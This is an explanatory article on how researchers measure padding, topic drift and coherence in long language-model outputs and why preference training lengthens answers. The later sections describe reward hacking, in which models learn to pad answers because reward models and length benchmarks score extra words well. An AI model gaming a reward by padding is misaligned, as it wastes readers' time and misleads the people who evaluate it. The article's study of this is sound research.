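# Measuring topical coherence and padding in long-form model outputs

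## What counts as padding, drift and incoherence?

Large language models can write documents thousands of words long, which tend to look finished, with headings, fluent sentences and a conclusion. Many of them also repeat themselves, wander from the question or include material the reader has no use for. Researchers therefore try to measure topical coherence, which is how well a text holds together and keeps to its subject, and padding, which is text an editor could cut without loss to the reader's purpose. These measurements help people compare models. They also matter in training, where scoring text badly can lead a developer to reward filler.

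Padding takes several forms. An irrelevant insertion is a sentence or passage unrelated to either the question or the surrounding text. Redundancy is content the document has already given, in the same or different words. A trivially true statement is true by definition or too familiar to teach the reader anything. Empty framing announces a subject or stresses its importance without adding content. Topic drift is a gradual movement away from the question across a document, though each step may seem natural.

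The invented answer below contains each of these once. It responds to the question "Why does bread go stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter?"

| | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The storage of bread is a subject with many interesting sides. | Empty framing |
| 2 | Bread goes stale mainly because its starch, which baking has softened, slowly returns to a firm, crystalline form. | Answer |
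| 3 | The change runs faster at refrigerator temperature than at room temperature. | Answer |
| 4 | Stale bread is less fresh than it used to be. | Trivially true |
| 5 | In a cold fridge, in other words, the starch hardens sooner than it does in a warm kitchen. | Redundancy |
| 6 | The tomb of the Roman baker Eurysaces still stands in Rome. | Irrelevant insertion |
| 7 | A freezer nearly stops the hardening, so sliced bread keeps well there. | Topic drift begins |
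| 8 | A full freezer also stays cold for longer in a power cut. | Topic drift continues |

Nothing in the answer is false. Sentences 2 and 3 answer the question in 29 words, and the remaining 74 words are padding for a reader who only wants to know why.

### Coherent text can still be padded

Whether a passage is padding depends on what the reader needs, whereas coherence depends on how the parts of a text fit together. *Discourse Coherence*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), distinguishes local coherence, the links between neighbouring sentences, from global coherence, the organisation of the whole text. A persuasive essay is globally coherent when its parts support one claim. "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul. She had to attend a conference" is locally coherent because the conference explains the trip. If the second sentence were "She likes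 spinach", the reader would have to invent a connection, such as a spinach shortage in France. Neighbouring sentences can also be linked by mentioning the same people and things, or by drawing on the same vocabulary.

Padding can have all of these links. Restatement is one of the standard relations in the Penn Discourse TreeBank, a collection of texts in which annotators marked how sentences connect, so the repeated sentence about the cold fridge counts as connected to the sentences before it. When a text drifts, each sentence can still connect to the last. The freezer follows naturally from the fridge, and the power cut from the freezer, so only a reader who remembers the question will notice that the text no longer mentions bread.

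Shared vocabulary is an especially weak guarantee of coherence. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, give an example of incoherence in which every sentence relates to temperature (climate change, polar bears, ice cream, Arctic ice, winter sports) but the sentences make no overall point. Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, deliberately created a similar fault by replacing one sentence of a document with an "intruder" from another document on a similar topic. In a short biography of an Irish handball player, the intruder reads "It is a twelve time Asian Champion". The subject is still sport, but "it" refers to nothing. Of the 100 altered documents they examined, 58 had a break in the flow of information and 26 had a logical impossibility, such as a man attending art school before his birth. In 27, the only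 fault was a factual error, so a text can be wrong without being visibly incoherent.

A summary can score high on one of these qualities and low on another, as a 2006 contest in automatic summarisation showed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked research groups for programs that could answer a complex question from 25 news articles, in at most 250 words. Assessors marked each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities separately. NIST also entered a deliberately crude baseline, which ignored the question and copied the opening of the most recent article. The table gives average marks from Dang (2006), *Overview of DUC 2006*, for that baseline and two of the 34 competing programs.

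| Program | Non-redundancy | Focus | Structure and coherence | Information that answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.64 | 4.56 | 4.22 | 2.04 |
| Language Computer Corporation | 4.50 | 4.28 | 3.28 | 3.08 |
| NK Trust | 4.50 | 2.50 | 1.16 | 1.68 |

The baseline, which copied text from a journalist, ranked first of 35 programs on focus and coherence but 34th on answering the question. NIST's assessors judged focus by whether the sentences related to the rest of the summary, without reference to the question, and the journalist had already written the text to be coherent. The NK Trust program's summaries had almost no repetition but were the least coherent in the contest.

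Answers from recent models can be both too long and incomplete. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 363 Stack Overflow questions about chip-design languages and had 19 engineers compare the accepted human answers with answers from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1. The engineers found unnecessary background, summaries or digressions in 69.1% of the model answers and 5.8% of the human ones, and 49.0% of the model answers did not fully cover what the accepted answer contained. They still found the model's answer more readable for 58.3% of the questions, and the human's for 35.1%. The engineers could see which answers came from a model, which may have biased their ratings, but bias alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in padding.

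### Padding for whom?

Whether a sentence is padding depends on who asked the question and why. The classic account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice starts from the idea that conversation is normally cooperative, so speakers share some purpose and each contribution should be what that purpose requires at that stage. He derives several maxims from this. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, and the maxim of relation is "Be relevant." For example, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not want a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth will be useful later. Similarly, a paragraph in a long document can be useful but come in the wrong place.

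Grice was unsure about the maxim against giving too much information, because excess might merely waste time and the relevance maxim might already cover it. But he also thought that surplus detail could raise side issues and that hearers could be misled by assuming it had some point. For example, a reader who trusts the answer about bread may look for a connection between the Roman tomb and starch. Grice also found it "exceedingly difficult" to say how relevance shifts during a conversation, given that people legitimately change the subject all the time. Drift is hard to label for the same reason, since no general rule identifies the sentence at which a natural change of subject becomes a departure.

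The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that the maxims can also conflict. A speaker may have to choose between giving less information than the hearer wants and making a statement without enough evidence. Trivially true sentences and empty framing are a tempting way to avoid this choice for any writer under pressure to make a document look full, because they add length with no risk of falsehood.

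Some labels in the bread example are provisional because they depend on purpose. Someone who asks the question while deciding where to store a fresh loaf would want the sentence about freezing bread. A food scientist would find the explanation of staling too elementary, and a child would need to know what "crystalline" means. Any definition is necessary for some readers and filler for others. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, allowed for this when they asked paid annotators to mark faults in news-style paragraphs. They counted off-topic, redundant and incoherent passages as errors, each with its own label. They classed technical jargon and claims that the annotator would have to look up as "reader issues", which they did not regard as errors. Annotators marked reader issues most often in text by human journalists.

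Whether text is redundant also depends on the reader. A summary at the end of a long manual repeats earlier material, but it may help a reader who has forgotten the beginning, and then it is not padding. Hu and colleagues counted alternative solutions to the same problem as redundant, but a second solution is new content, and an engineer will need it if the first doesn't work with their software. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) sorted the text of model answers by function, with categories for the minimal answer, helpful additions, explanation, conversational phrases, redundancy and irrelevance. Their example of a helpful addition is a remark that Paris is a centre of art and culture, in an answer that names it as the capital of France. That remark doesn't help someone who only needs the name for a crossword. The two annotators disagreed mainly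 about redundancy, particularly where repeated material was mixed in with the answer and additions to it.

Length alone is therefore a poor measure of padding. Cutting the bread answer to its opening sentence would make it short but useless. A 3,000-word reply might be far too long for a question about a capital city and too short for one about how to wire a house. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) judges verbosity separately for each combination of model and instruction, since different tasks may call for different lengths. This accounts for differences between tasks, but it can't identify padding that a model adds every time, because it compares the model's responses only with each other.

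### Scores and the people who check them

To turn such judgements into numbers, evaluators can use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, often with a rubric in its instructions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes simple instructions for a judge to rate verbosity from 0 to 4. The judge should first consider the minimum needed to answer the question well, and then whether each paragraph adds something new and useful. A short, direct answer scores 1, one with useful context scores 2, and one with noticeable filler scores 3. The judge should reserve 4 for dramatic padding throughout. The bread answer deserves at least a 3 on this scale.

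A reward model also scores answers, but developers train it to predict which of several answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train another model. If the reward model favours longer answers whose content is no better, it has a length bias, and the new model can learn to write longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that both preference models and model judges can favour answers that merely appear more thorough.

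Another approach is to take the text apart. A claim is a single statement that an evaluator can check by itself. Factual precision is the share of checked claims that the evidence supports:

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{checked claims}}$$

To measure recall, the evaluator lists in advance the facts that a good answer should contain, known as nuggets, and counts how many of them appear. Suppose an evaluator takes one claim from every sentence about bread except the empty opening. All seven claims are true, so precision is 7/7. The answer also contains both nuggets, that starch turns crystalline and that cold speeds up the change, so recall is 2/2. It gets full marks on both measures, although 72% of its words are padding.

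Precision and recall also describe how well a tool finds defects. If a program flags only the tomb and the empty opening, its precision is 2/2 because both are padding. It misses four other padded sentences, so its recall is 2/6.

Entailment gives a stricter way to state two of the defects. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The two sentences comparing fridge and kitchen roughly entail each other, so whichever comes later is redundant. "Stale bread is less fresh than it used to be" is true by definition, so any text entails it.

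All these methods rest at some point on human labels, and so on whether two people label the same text alike. The plain rate of agreement misleads when a defect is rare, because two annotators who almost never flag anything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

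Suppose two people read 100 sentences and each flags five as irrelevant, with two sentences in common. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither flagged, so $p_o$ is 0.94. Chance agreement is $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is only 0.37. If each had flagged half the sentences, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. Hu and colleagues, whose labels were common, report 91.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.84.

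Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and does not fall so sharply for rare labels. In the invented example it is 0.93. Shaib and colleagues found nearly the same combination in real data for low information density, a label with a prevalence of 7.3%. One pair of annotators had a kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.94. Treating the higher figure as the true one would be a mistake, because in the invented example it mostly reflects the 92 sentences that nobody flagged. The relevant sentences for judging whether people recognise the same filler are the eight that at least one annotator flagged, and the annotators agreed on two of those.

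## How much excess text do models produce, and how is it counted?

If evaluators agree on the shortest good answer, they can subtract its length from the length of the model's response, which avoids arguments over individual sentences. If no such answer exists, they can label each stretch of text by its function or estimate how much information the text carries per word. Bad text can score well on any of these measures.

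### Length beyond the shortest good answer

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduces YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a very short reply. For each prompt, the developers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, meaning the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. If that answer has $B_i$ characters and model $M$ responds with $L_i(M)$ characters, the excess is

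$$\text{excess}_i(M) = \max\{0,\; L_i(M) - B_i\}$$

The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984, which came out in 1949." has 49, so its excess is 36 characters. "Aldous Huxley" is wrong but also has 13 characters, so it gets a perfect score of zero. The developers did not check correctness because they expected almost any model to get such easy questions right.

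The prompts fall into three categories. In 60 of them the user makes no clear request ("42", a row of smileys, "it doesn't work"), and the ideal reply is a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a simple fact, and 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command. The developers take a model's median excess in each category and average the three medians. They tested 76 models that were available at the end of 2025, including these:

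| Model | Unclear request | Simple fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The typical excess of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on factual questions is roughly what a full-sentence answer adds. For example, "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter". Few readers would call that padding, but an excess of 300 characters is harder to justify. Asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 also described the Petri dish, the later development of the drug and the Nobel Prize, then added a summary. Unclear requests led to long replies even from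 models that were brief elsewhere. Given the prompt "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and a baseball player's shirt number, among other things.

Newer models were not more concise. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest average of all 76 models. Among the 57 with a known release date, later ones wrote slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Small differences in rank also mean little. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged ten characters more than GPT-5.2, but its 95% confidence interval extends 29 characters either way.

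The method depends on people agreeing about the minimal answer, but they can disagree even on simple questions. In the bread and refrigerator example, the two sentences that answer the question have 29 words, so the full 103-word answer has an excess of 74 words. Another evaluator might accept the eight-word answer "Because its starch recrystallises faster in the cold", which raises the excess to 95. YapBench's developers rewrote or removed prompts that repeatedly caused this kind of disagreement. That makes the scores more reliable, but it also restricts the benchmark to questions where padding is easiest to define. A 3,000-word report has no single minimal version. The formula also ignores answers that are too short, so outside these easy prompts a model could score well by leaving things out.

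### Labelling text by function

Labelling the words in a response is a way to count excess text without needing a single shortest answer. Poddar and colleagues took 500 responses by ten models to questions from five datasets, and two of the researchers sorted the words into six categories. On average, the minimal answer made up about 42% of a response, helpful additions 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations 11.5% and conversational phrases 5.2%, which leaves roughly 2% for redundancy.

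About a quarter of the text is irrelevant, conversational or redundant, and almost any reader could do without it. For a reader who wants only the answer, 58% of the text is padding.

The 18% figure for irrelevant text is not a reliable estimate for current models, because most of the models studied were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and some failed to stop. On questions about tweets, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), while the reference answers averaged 4. The researchers cut off every response at about 2,000 tokens. Phi-3 models produced much of the irrelevant text, whereas responses from OpenAI's models were mostly the minimal answer. The researchers also counted endlessly repeating strings as irrelevant rather than redundant, which may be why redundancy looks so rare.

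Both annotators labelled the first 50 responses, and their agreement was 0.764 on a scale where 1 means identical spans. That is reasonable for such a fuzzy task, but only one person checked each of the other 450. In about 19% of responses, the minimal answer came after other text, usually pleasantries, which a length count would miss. Cutting every response to a fixed length would therefore sometimes remove the answer and keep the padding.

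### Information per word

Hand labelling is slow, so researchers have looked for programs that estimate how dense a text is. The one that needs the least computation is an ordinary file compressor such as gzip, which replaces any string that has already appeared with a pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. Papers define the compression ratio in opposite ways. If 1,000 bytes shrink to 400, the ratio is 0.4 in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026), which divides the compressed size by the original, and 2.5 in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which divides the original size by the compressed. Repetitive text therefore gets a low value in the first paper and a high value in the second.

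Hadad and colleagues compared passages of about 480 words by people and by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and found that the models' passages compressed more. The gap widened after about 20 sentences, as the models' text became steadily more compressible while the human text levelled off. This fits the common complaint that models repeat themselves in long documents. But *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), which studies attempts to make model text seem human, reports that human text compressed more, to 54.1% of its original size compared with 58.7% for model text. The direction of the difference evidently depends on which models and kinds of writing researchers compare.

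Length also distorts the compression ratio, because a longer text gives the compressor more earlier material to match. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a collection of full news articles had a ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences had a ratio of 2.37. This difference doesn't show that the articles became more repetitive after the third sentence. The paper concludes that scores for texts of different lengths are not comparable.

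Even when texts are the same length, compression is a poor way to detect most padding. It would catch a sentence copied word for word but largely miss the restatement in the bread example ("In a cold fridge, in other words, the starch hardens sooner..."), which shares few strings with the sentence it repeats. The irrelevant sentence about the tomb of Eurysaces contains rare words, so it would make the answer look denser. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) points out that text can also be predictable for reasons other than repeated content. A standard form compresses well even if its reader needs every line. The least compressible texts that Hadad and colleagues tested were words drawn at random from a vocabulary, so this measure would rate meaningless text as the densest.

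Propositional idea density, a measure from research on ageing, is the number of separate statements in a text divided by the number of words. *Idea Density and Grammatical Complexity as Neurocognitive Markers* gives the example "The old man walked slowly down the dusty road." This sentence makes five statements in nine words, a density of 0.56: the man is old, he walked, he walked slowly, the road is dusty, and he went down it. Software estimates the number of statements by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions and then, as *Propositional density* explains, applying correction rules. Shaib and colleagues use this estimate as one of their measures of "slop".

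A count based on grammar doesn't measure whether a statement was worth making. In "Stale bread is less fresh than it used to be", seven of the ten words are of the listed kinds, a raw density of 0.70. In "The change runs faster at refrigerator temperature than at room temperature", which is half of the real answer, five of the eleven are, or 0.45. Correction rules would change these numbers somewhat, but they too are based on grammar. In speech samples from 30 people, *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* found essentially no correlation (0.05) between idea density and a separate measure of how much meaning the sentences carried.

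*Idea density for predicting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech* (2017) describes a version better suited to this purpose, semantic idea density, which is the number of nuggets in a text divided by the number of words. The padded bread answer scores 2/103, or 0.019, and its two useful sentences alone score 2/29, or 0.069. The measure correctly ranks the padded answer lower, but somebody has to list the nuggets first, and any useful fact missing from the list counts as filler.

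Dividing by length can also produce a measure that reflects little except length. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) defines information density as the number of extracted keywords per word. Nearly every response reached the maximum number of keywords the software would extract, so density was an almost perfect inverse of word count. The researchers noticed this and did not treat density as separate evidence of efficiency.

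### Shortening the answer, or scoring what each sentence adds

ConCISE, which Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, propose as a measure of conciseness, uses a language model to find out how far an answer can shrink. The model writes a summary in new words, a summary made of sentences from the original, and a version with all non-essential words removed. Another prompt then asks a model whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names and dates. If the original has $|A|$ words and the short versions have $|S_1|$, $|S_2|$ and $|S_3|$, the score is the average share of words kept:

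$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|S_1|}{|A|} + \frac{|S_2|}{|A|} + \frac{|S_3|}{|A|}\right)$$

A 100-word answer that shrinks to 30, 40 and 50 words scores 0.40. An answer that cannot shrink at all scores 1.

To test ConCISE, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o lengthen them with repetition and filler, without adding facts. Three people rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5 and also judged which answer in a pair was more concise. The rank correlation between ConCISE and the ratings was between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on which model ConCISE used to shorten the answers. ConCISE agreed with people on 90% to 94% of the pairs. A GPT model asked to pick the more concise answer agreed with them on only 39%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

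The 94% is less impressive than it sounds because the instructions required GPT-4o to make the padded answers "notably longer", so a plain word count might have picked out the concise ones just as well. Ghafari and colleagues did not include that comparison. Natural padding is also harder to recognise than filler written on request. The check compares each short version with the original answer, so a version of the bread answer without Eurysaces would fail for losing a name, even though the mention of his tomb is the clearest padding in it. The researchers, who work at a bank, also note that a legally required disclosure may look like filler but still have to stay.

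He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, score what each sentence adds to those before it. Their program turns every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A sentence earns more if its embedding is close to that of the question, and less if earlier sentences already point in the same direction. The gain from a sentence with embedding $\mathbf{z}$ is

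$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \alpha\, \mathbf{z}^{\top}\mathbf{J}^{-1}\mathbf{z}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ grows with the sentence's relevance to the question, and the matrix $\mathbf{J}$ records which embedding directions the text has already covered. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and the sentence's embedding has length 1. With the researchers' default settings, the first copy of the sentence gains 0.55, an exact repeat gains 0.26, and a third copy gains 0.17. An equally relevant sentence in a completely new direction would still gain 0.55.

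The researchers tested this on 100 real answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and model responses. They added irrelevant text, repeated text or new relevant text, in amounts up to twice the length of the original answer. The table shows the average rise in score at that maximum for three embedding models.

| Embedding program | Irrelevant text | Repeated text | New relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
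| Potion | 0.012 (0.19%) | 0.068 (1.77%) | 5.184 (104%) |
| MiniLM | 0.032 (0.48%) | 0.111 (2.45%) | 5.697 (105%) |
| Qwen3 (the default) | 0.062 (1.19%) | 0.069 (0.75%) | 6.589 (122%) |

Tripling an answer's length with filler barely changed the score, while tripling it with new material roughly doubled the score. Of the automatic measures here, this one has the most direct evidence that it doesn't rise with length alone. But the test was easy. The irrelevant text came from answers to unrelated prompts, and the researchers kept only passages whose embeddings were far from the question. The score discounts sentences by that same distance, so these passages were almost certain to add little. The repeated text copied units already in the answer rather than paraphrasing them. Topic drift would be harder to detect, since a sentence about bread in the freezer is close to a question about bread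 in the refrigerator.

The measure's formula never gives a sentence a negative gain, so adding text never lowers the score, and a long answer full of relevant but unnecessary detail will score higher than a short, sufficient one. The measure also doesn't check whether statements are true. When the researchers paired correct statements with false ones, such as the wrong capital for a country, the default program with mild relevance weighting scored the correct version higher only about 66% of the time. Other settings raised this above 90%.

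### When the prompt demands length

So far the shorter of two equally good answers has been the better one. But users also ask for long documents, and several benchmarks test whether models deliver the length requested. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, built VOLTBench, in which prompts ask for stories, code libraries and other texts of between 5 and 500 sections. They ran each prompt five times. If $\mu$ is the average length of the five outputs and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, they report the relative variation and the closeness of the average to the target $T$:

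$$\text{variation} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\mu - T|}{T}\right)$$

The results below are for tasks of 100 sections, with a target of 20,000 words inferred from the accuracy figures. The last column is a model judge's score for story quality.

| Model | Average words | Variation | Length accuracy | Story quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 88.7% |
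| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 4.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 9.3% | 84.7% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 31.6% | 66.7% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table does not show what current models can do, but it helps in interpreting the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the steadiest length because it stopped early at about the same point every time, and the judge still rated its 176 words highly for quality. LongWriter, which its developers trained specially for long outputs, came closest to the target length, but the researchers say that it often did so through meaningless repetition. Other models stopped after a few sections with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful", or jumped from an early section to the last.

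Neither formula measures padding. A program that printed the same 200-word chapter 100 times, in all five runs, would have perfect accuracy and no variation. VOLTBench checks content separately. For structured tasks such as code, a program tests whether each section is correct, and a model judge rates the stories. The researchers also counted repeated phrases when they tested their own method, which stops a model from ending its output before it has written every section. With this method, a small Qwen model averaged 15,651 words, repeated itself less than the comparison models, and scored 86.7% for story quality, the same as without the method. This suggests that the added length was not just repetition, though it doesn't show that readers would want that much text.

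LIFEBench is another test of how well models follow length instructions. According to *Length Value Model* (2026), it combines 360 tasks with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or Chinese characters), and three instructions ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 prompts. Its two main scores, according to *LARFT* (2026), are the share of responses close enough to the target and the average relative distance from it. Since every task appears with every target, the same reasoning puzzle can have a limit of 128 words in one prompt and a required length of 8,192 in another. If 128 words are enough to solve it, a model can meet the larger target only by adding about 8,000 words that the solution does not need, and it will score well for doing so.

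LongBench-Write covers requests for between 500 and more than 10,000 words. *LARFT* notes that the benchmark's length score penalizes responses more for being too short than for being too long. A model that is unsure how much it has written therefore does better to write too much than too little.

*LongWeave* (2025) reports length alongside separate scores for content. Its prompts asked for 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 874, 1,272, 1,405 and 1,585. The model's output less than doubled while the requested length grew eightfold. Across models, length did not correlate directly with task performance, and many models that wrote more scored lower. Comparing length with scores gives more evidence of padding than a word count alone, but it doesn't identify which passages were filler.

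### Do models write more when they are unsure?

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) reported that language models, like people, often use more words than they need when they don't know an answer. They named this verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told them to reply as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose 29% of the time on average across five datasets. The abstract gives 50% for GPT-4, but that is GPT-4o's result on one dataset, questions about books and films.

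Verbose replies were also worse. The researchers measured recall, defined as the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. This measure if anything favours longer replies, yet concise replies scored 12 percentage points higher on average and 20 points higher on questions about scientific papers. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verbose replies had higher recall on the book and film questions. Some verbose replies repeated the question or added detail. Others were vague ("It is very large", when asked how many items a dataset contained) or listed several possibilities ("Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the answer was bunny costumes).

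Zhang and colleagues then estimated how uncertain four of the models were. For open models, they used the probabilities the models gave to their own words. Uncertainty rose with the length of the reply. The researchers suggest that when a model is certain of the answer, one informative word is clearly the most probable way to begin, whereas when it is uncertain, the probabilities are flatter and it may begin with a safe, empty word that needs more words after it to be grammatical.

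Uncertainty could plausibly make replies longer, but the evidence is a correlation, and hard questions could cause both long replies and wrong ones. The three-token threshold is also very strict. "It is very large" counts as verbose, though its real fault is that it doesn't answer the question. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment tested replies of a few words, so it can't show that uncertainty causes padding in reports.

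More recent evidence on the reasoning that models write before they answer is mixed. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a set of chemistry problems, the ten best models all wrote more on problems they failed than on those they solved. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of a model's reasoning and its confidence. Longer reasoning on a hard problem is not padding if the problem requires it.

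Uncertainty about facts also can't explain the long replies to unclear requests in YapBench. A model that receives only "42" may well be unsure what the user wants, but it has no factual question to answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* attributes these replies to a general habit of offering substantial help instead of asking what the user meant. If that is right, the extra text is more likely to come from training than from ignorance, since a model could have learned that longer replies earn higher scores.

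## Why does preference training lengthen answers, and what do length corrections fix?

Developers often finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards it according to a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. People have a mild and sensible preference for fuller answers, because these often include a caveat or an example that shorter ones lack. Training can turn this mild preference into a strong tendency for the model to write long answers.

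### How a slight preference grows

A reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Developers usually fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose answer A over answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time even when both are equally good. The reward model fits this by scoring the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The comparisons don't record why people chose an answer, so they can't show whether people preferred the length itself or the useful detail that often comes with it.

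The next stage of training raises the chat model's reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. A setting called $\beta$ controls how close. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for the best trade-off between the two aims, in which each answer $y$ gets a new probability:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

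If people prefer the long answer by three to two, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the model was equally likely to write either answer before training, then at the optimum it is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely to write the long one. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it also isn't limited to the two answers that people compared. If the score keeps rising with length, the model can end up writing answers longer than any that people saw.

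The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that preference training lengthens answers because of compression. A reward model reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number, which best preserves features that are easy to detect. Adding words is easier than reasoning better, so training lengthens answers first. The hypothesis applies equally to flattery and formatting.

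Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that, in three RLHF experiments, most of the rise in reward came from longer answers rather than from better answers of the same length. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the models still made most of the usual gains over the starting models, according to a model judge. Either standard RLHF had taught the models little besides length, or the judge also favoured longer answers.

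### Newer reward models can penalise length

Reward models have changed since then. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they took a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words) by Llama 3.1, then had the same model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, for both the concise and expanded versions. Without length bias, the two rates would be the same.

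All five reward models had a significant gap. The oldest, from 2023, did no better than chance with solutions of ordinary length but usually scored the correct solution higher when that solution was much longer, so it was evidently responding to length. Several newer models had the opposite problem, and were more likely to score a wrong solution above a correct one if the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Marking down a 477-word solution to a school maths problem may be reasonable, but it is a fault if a wrong solution scores higher as a result.

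The direction of the bias can also change with the training set-up. Two experiments used one of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to train the same chat model, Qwen3-8B. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B on requests from real chat users, and its average answer doubled in length. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained it on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat, and its average answer became 21% shorter. When they replaced Skywork with GPT-5 as the judge, answers became 37% longer.

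In that second experiment, the longer answers were also better. Accuracy on the school maths problems rose from 32% to 92% with GPT-5 as the judge, but fell to zero with the Skywork reward model. A developer therefore can't predict from a reward model's name, or from one test of it, whether training with it will lengthen answers or whether any extra length will be padding.

### Charging for length during training

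The simplest correction subtracts a charge for length from the reward. If $R$ is the reward for quality, $\ell$ the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ the average length of the model's answers to the same prompt, the corrected reward could be

$$R_{\text{subtract}} = R - \lambda\frac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. Li and colleagues point out that subtraction gives credit for brevity whatever the quality of the answer, so a model can earn reward just by writing less. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), divides the reward instead:

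$$R_{\text{GR3}} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

An answer with zero quality reward gets zero reward under GR3, however short it is. The table compares the two formulas on three invented answers to one prompt, using a large length penalty for the subtractive formula and the researchers' own setting for GR3.

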